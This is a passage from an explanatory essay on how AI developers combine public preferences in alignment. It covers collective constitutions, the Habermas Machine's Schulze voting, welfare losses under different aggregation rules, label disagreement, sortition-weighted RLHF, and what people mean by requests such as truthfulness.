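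2. Polis, an online discussion platform, sorted people into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
3. The researchers multiplied the two groups' agreement rates to give each statement a score, called group-aware consensus.
4. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

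The third step calculates Nash welfare, using groups in place of people and agreement rates in place of utilities. Each group counts equally, whatever its size, so a group containing 30 per cent of participants has the same weight as one containing 70 per cent.

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 65% | 88% | 0.64 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

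The first statement has more supporters, but only the second passes. A statement that both groups like equally needs about 85 per cent support in each to pass. With three groups and the same cut-off, it would need about 90 per cent in each, so the result depends partly on how the software divides people into groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. This is only partly right, since a statement that either group mostly rejects can't pass. But the aggregation rule gives little protection to minorities too small or scattered to form a group. If a tenth of each group opposes a statement and everyone else agrees, the product is 0.81 and the statement passes.

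The more serious limitation is that this rule finds points of agreement but does not settle disagreements. Suppose the nine people who want a warning form one group and the seven who don't form the other. Statements for and against warnings then both score 0, so the constitution omits warnings, and whether the model gives them by default depends on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

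Participants agreed about most statements, so the choice of rule probably mattered less here than it would for a disputed default. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Few developers seem to have followed this example. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write that they could find no other step towards a more participatory version of Anthropic's method.

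### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts statements of common ground for groups that are discussing a political question. Its predecessor, the system that Bakker and colleagues built in 2022, chose statements with a welfare function. The newer system holds a simulated election, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes:

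1. Each person writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several possible group statements.
2. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
3. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft.
4. People criticise the draft, the language model writes revised versions, and the Schulze method picks the final statement.

The Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. Among the 23 people who ranked three answers, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13 and C beats A with 15. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 13, which is more than A's 12 votes against B, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because its direct win has 13 votes and the chain from C through A to B has a strength of only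 12. B therefore wins, as it did under ranked pairs.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, and that the system included dissenting voices instead of simply appealing to the majority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. For example, if nine people favour warnings and seven oppose them, a draft that recommends warnings would beat one that rejects them.

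Both descriptions can be accurate. The minority's criticisms can shape the revised drafts, but the voting rule doesn't guarantee this, so it depends on how the language model responds to them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* therefore calls for a rule that gives minorities some influence in every possible discussion. It also questions whether four drafts are enough to choose from. If none of the four reflects the minority's view, changing the voting rule won't help.

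*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that designers could adjust the voting rule to amplify minority voices. But a reward model predicts the votes, so people whose views it predicts badly will lose influence under any rule. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take so much of participants' time. More people could then take part, but the outcome would depend even more on how well a model represents them.

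A rule that returns one winner also discards other answers that people would have accepted. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) studied feedback from 20 Malaysian participants, each of whom accepted more than one answer per prompt on average. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. A developer who knows that most people would accept either answer can choose between them on other grounds, such as which one the others object to less.

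### Four sets of real preferences

We can't tell from these public processes what a different rule would have done for the same people. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on four existing sets of choices. They estimated how much weight each person gives to each feature of an option and calculated how well everyone would do under each rule. They measured welfare as a person's gain over picking between each pair of options at random.

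The table shows how much of the utilitarian rule's total gain would be lost if a randomly drawn person made each decision. The majority margin is the winning side's share of the vote minus the losing side's.

| Choices | Loss under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which of two model answers is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
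| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is larger where votes are closer, because a randomly drawn person then sides with the minority more often. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features count in an option's favour but differed over how much they count. In the other two sets, people often also disagreed about whether a feature counts for or against an option. The kind of disagreement doesn't predict the loss by itself, since the loss was higher for food donations than for model answers. The food data come from only 19 people, so that figure is weak evidence about other groups.

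The choices between model answers, made by 2,387 annotators, are the data closest to a developer's problem. The utilitarian rule, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of these annotators worse off than random answers would, which happens when a rule tends to select features that a person dislikes. When the models followed preferences decisively, welfare varied least between people under random dictatorship. RLHF had the second-lowest variation, but it was much higher. So a developer who replaced RLHF with the utilitarian rule would raise total welfare but might widen the differences between people.

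A welfare floor removes the worst outcomes, but each increase in the floor reduces average welfare by at least as much as an equal increase before it. A few annotators account for most of this loss, and removing one of them from the dataset would make everyone else better off. The floor is meant to protect these annotators, though a developer might be tempted to discard them as outliers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest a softer rule, which limits a person's loss in proportion to the group's benefit. With a weight of 0.8 on a person's own welfare and 0.2 on the group's average, the rule can make someone one point worse off than under the current default only if the average rises by at least four points. This would protect people from pointless losses without letting one person block a large improvement.

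All these results depend on how accurately the estimated weights describe people. On choices left out of the fitting, the models correctly predicted 87.8 per cent for kidneys, 74.5 per cent for model answers and 60.1 per cent for the self-driving car. Errors in the weights look like disagreement, so they may exaggerate the loss for the self-driving car. Estimates of how much worse off one person's participation leaves another are less reliable still, and too rough to single out individuals. When the researchers split each annotator's comparisons in half and estimated these effects separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 for model answers and 0.08 for the self-driving car.

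Pairwise comparisons can't capture some priorities at all. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, note that proportionality, equal treatment and similar aims concern the whole pattern of decisions. Someone who wants older patients to get a proportionate share of kidneys can't give a fixed answer when choosing between two patients, because the answer depends on who got the other kidneys. The fitted model would treat this person's answers as inconsistent and might give their views little weight. Flanigan and Si's analysis suggests that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want.

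### Keeping or removing disagreement in the labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on labels combined in different ways, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues only calculated what models would do. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and the raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' answers.

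| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than using the majority's rating did. The amount of data may explain some of this, because keeping every rating gives about three labels per answer instead of one. It could also explain why keeping only unanimous ratings did so badly, since that leaves about 15 per cent of the answers. But averaging gives one label per answer, as majority voting does, and it still reduced toxicity 45 per cent more, probably because an average keeps some information about the dissenting rater. If two people rate an answer 1, the majority's rating is 1 whether the third person chooses 2 or 5, but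 the rounded average is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

This is good evidence against flattening labels when teaching a model something nearly everyone wants, such as less toxic answers. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, not each group's satisfaction with the result. No similar measure exists for the warnings dial, where people disagree about which direction is better.

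The study also tested how much the choice of raters matters. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The difference between averaging and majority labels was about twice as large, at 0.071.

### Who is counted

Changing whose preferences are counted, or how much weight they get, can also affect the result more than changing the aggregation rule. On the warnings dial, consulting two more people moved the median from 3 to 8, and counting the people at 8 and 10 twice would have the same effect.

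Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used sortition, the lottery method that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to try to correct an unrepresentative sample. They started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models, and set quotas to match the American population in age, gender, education, religion and three other characteristics. The lottery picks a panel of 145 that meets the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This applies maximin, with a way of breaking ties, to people's chances of selection instead of to their welfare.

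One model learned only from a single panel of 145 people chosen by the lottery. Another learned from all 1,394 people, with each person's influence proportional to their chance of selection. To test the models, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from Anthropic's experiment and judge which answers best followed that constitution.

The single-panel model beat a model trained on everyone equally in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, while the reweighted model did so in only 52 per cent. This gap is puzzling because the reweighted training objective is exactly the average of the single-panel objective over all the panels that the lottery could draw. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have been unusually favourable. The single-panel model was also trained on a tenth as many comparisons, each repeated about ten times as often. When Sana and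 colleagues shortened its training, its lead shrank a little but didn't disappear. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of representativeness alone.

The quotas also matched Americans by age, education and religion, but not by country. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. British raters who fit the quotas filled Americans' places, although the two groups might well disagree about how an assistant should behave.

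The single-panel model came first under all six methods that the researchers used to combine the judge's rankings, including the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules. But all the rankings came from one judge model, and they mostly agreed with each other. Different rules are much more likely to pick different winners when voters disagree.

### One word, several demands

Even when a process includes the right people and uses a sensible rule, their requests can be misinterpreted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an ideal AI model, also from PRISM. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of people, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

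People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted to see every side and make up their own minds, and a few wanted views that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A statement such as "the AI should be truthful" would easily pass a consensus filter, but these people would disagree about which answers to disputed questions are truthful.

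Other requests conflicted. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned how human an assistant should seem, 57 per cent wanted it to be more human and 33 per cent wanted the opposite. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails, which limit what a model will say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent rejected them. These figures are approximate, because two people who coded the same replies agreed only moderately. The replies were also short, so someone who didn't mention guardrails may still care about them.

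People's stated priorities can also differ from what they rate highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that an answer's length was most strongly associated with its rating, although the survey of people's priorities hadn't asked about length. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with lower ratings. A developer who added up such ratings might conclude that people want long answers without warnings, even if many of the same people had asked for brevity and caution.

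Many of the written instructions also included conditions. One person wrote that an assistant should never sound human unless asked to, and several accepted guardrails as long as users could override them after a warning. A choice between two answers can't record such conditions. A developer could learn about them by asking separately what the assistant should do by default and what users should be allowed to change.
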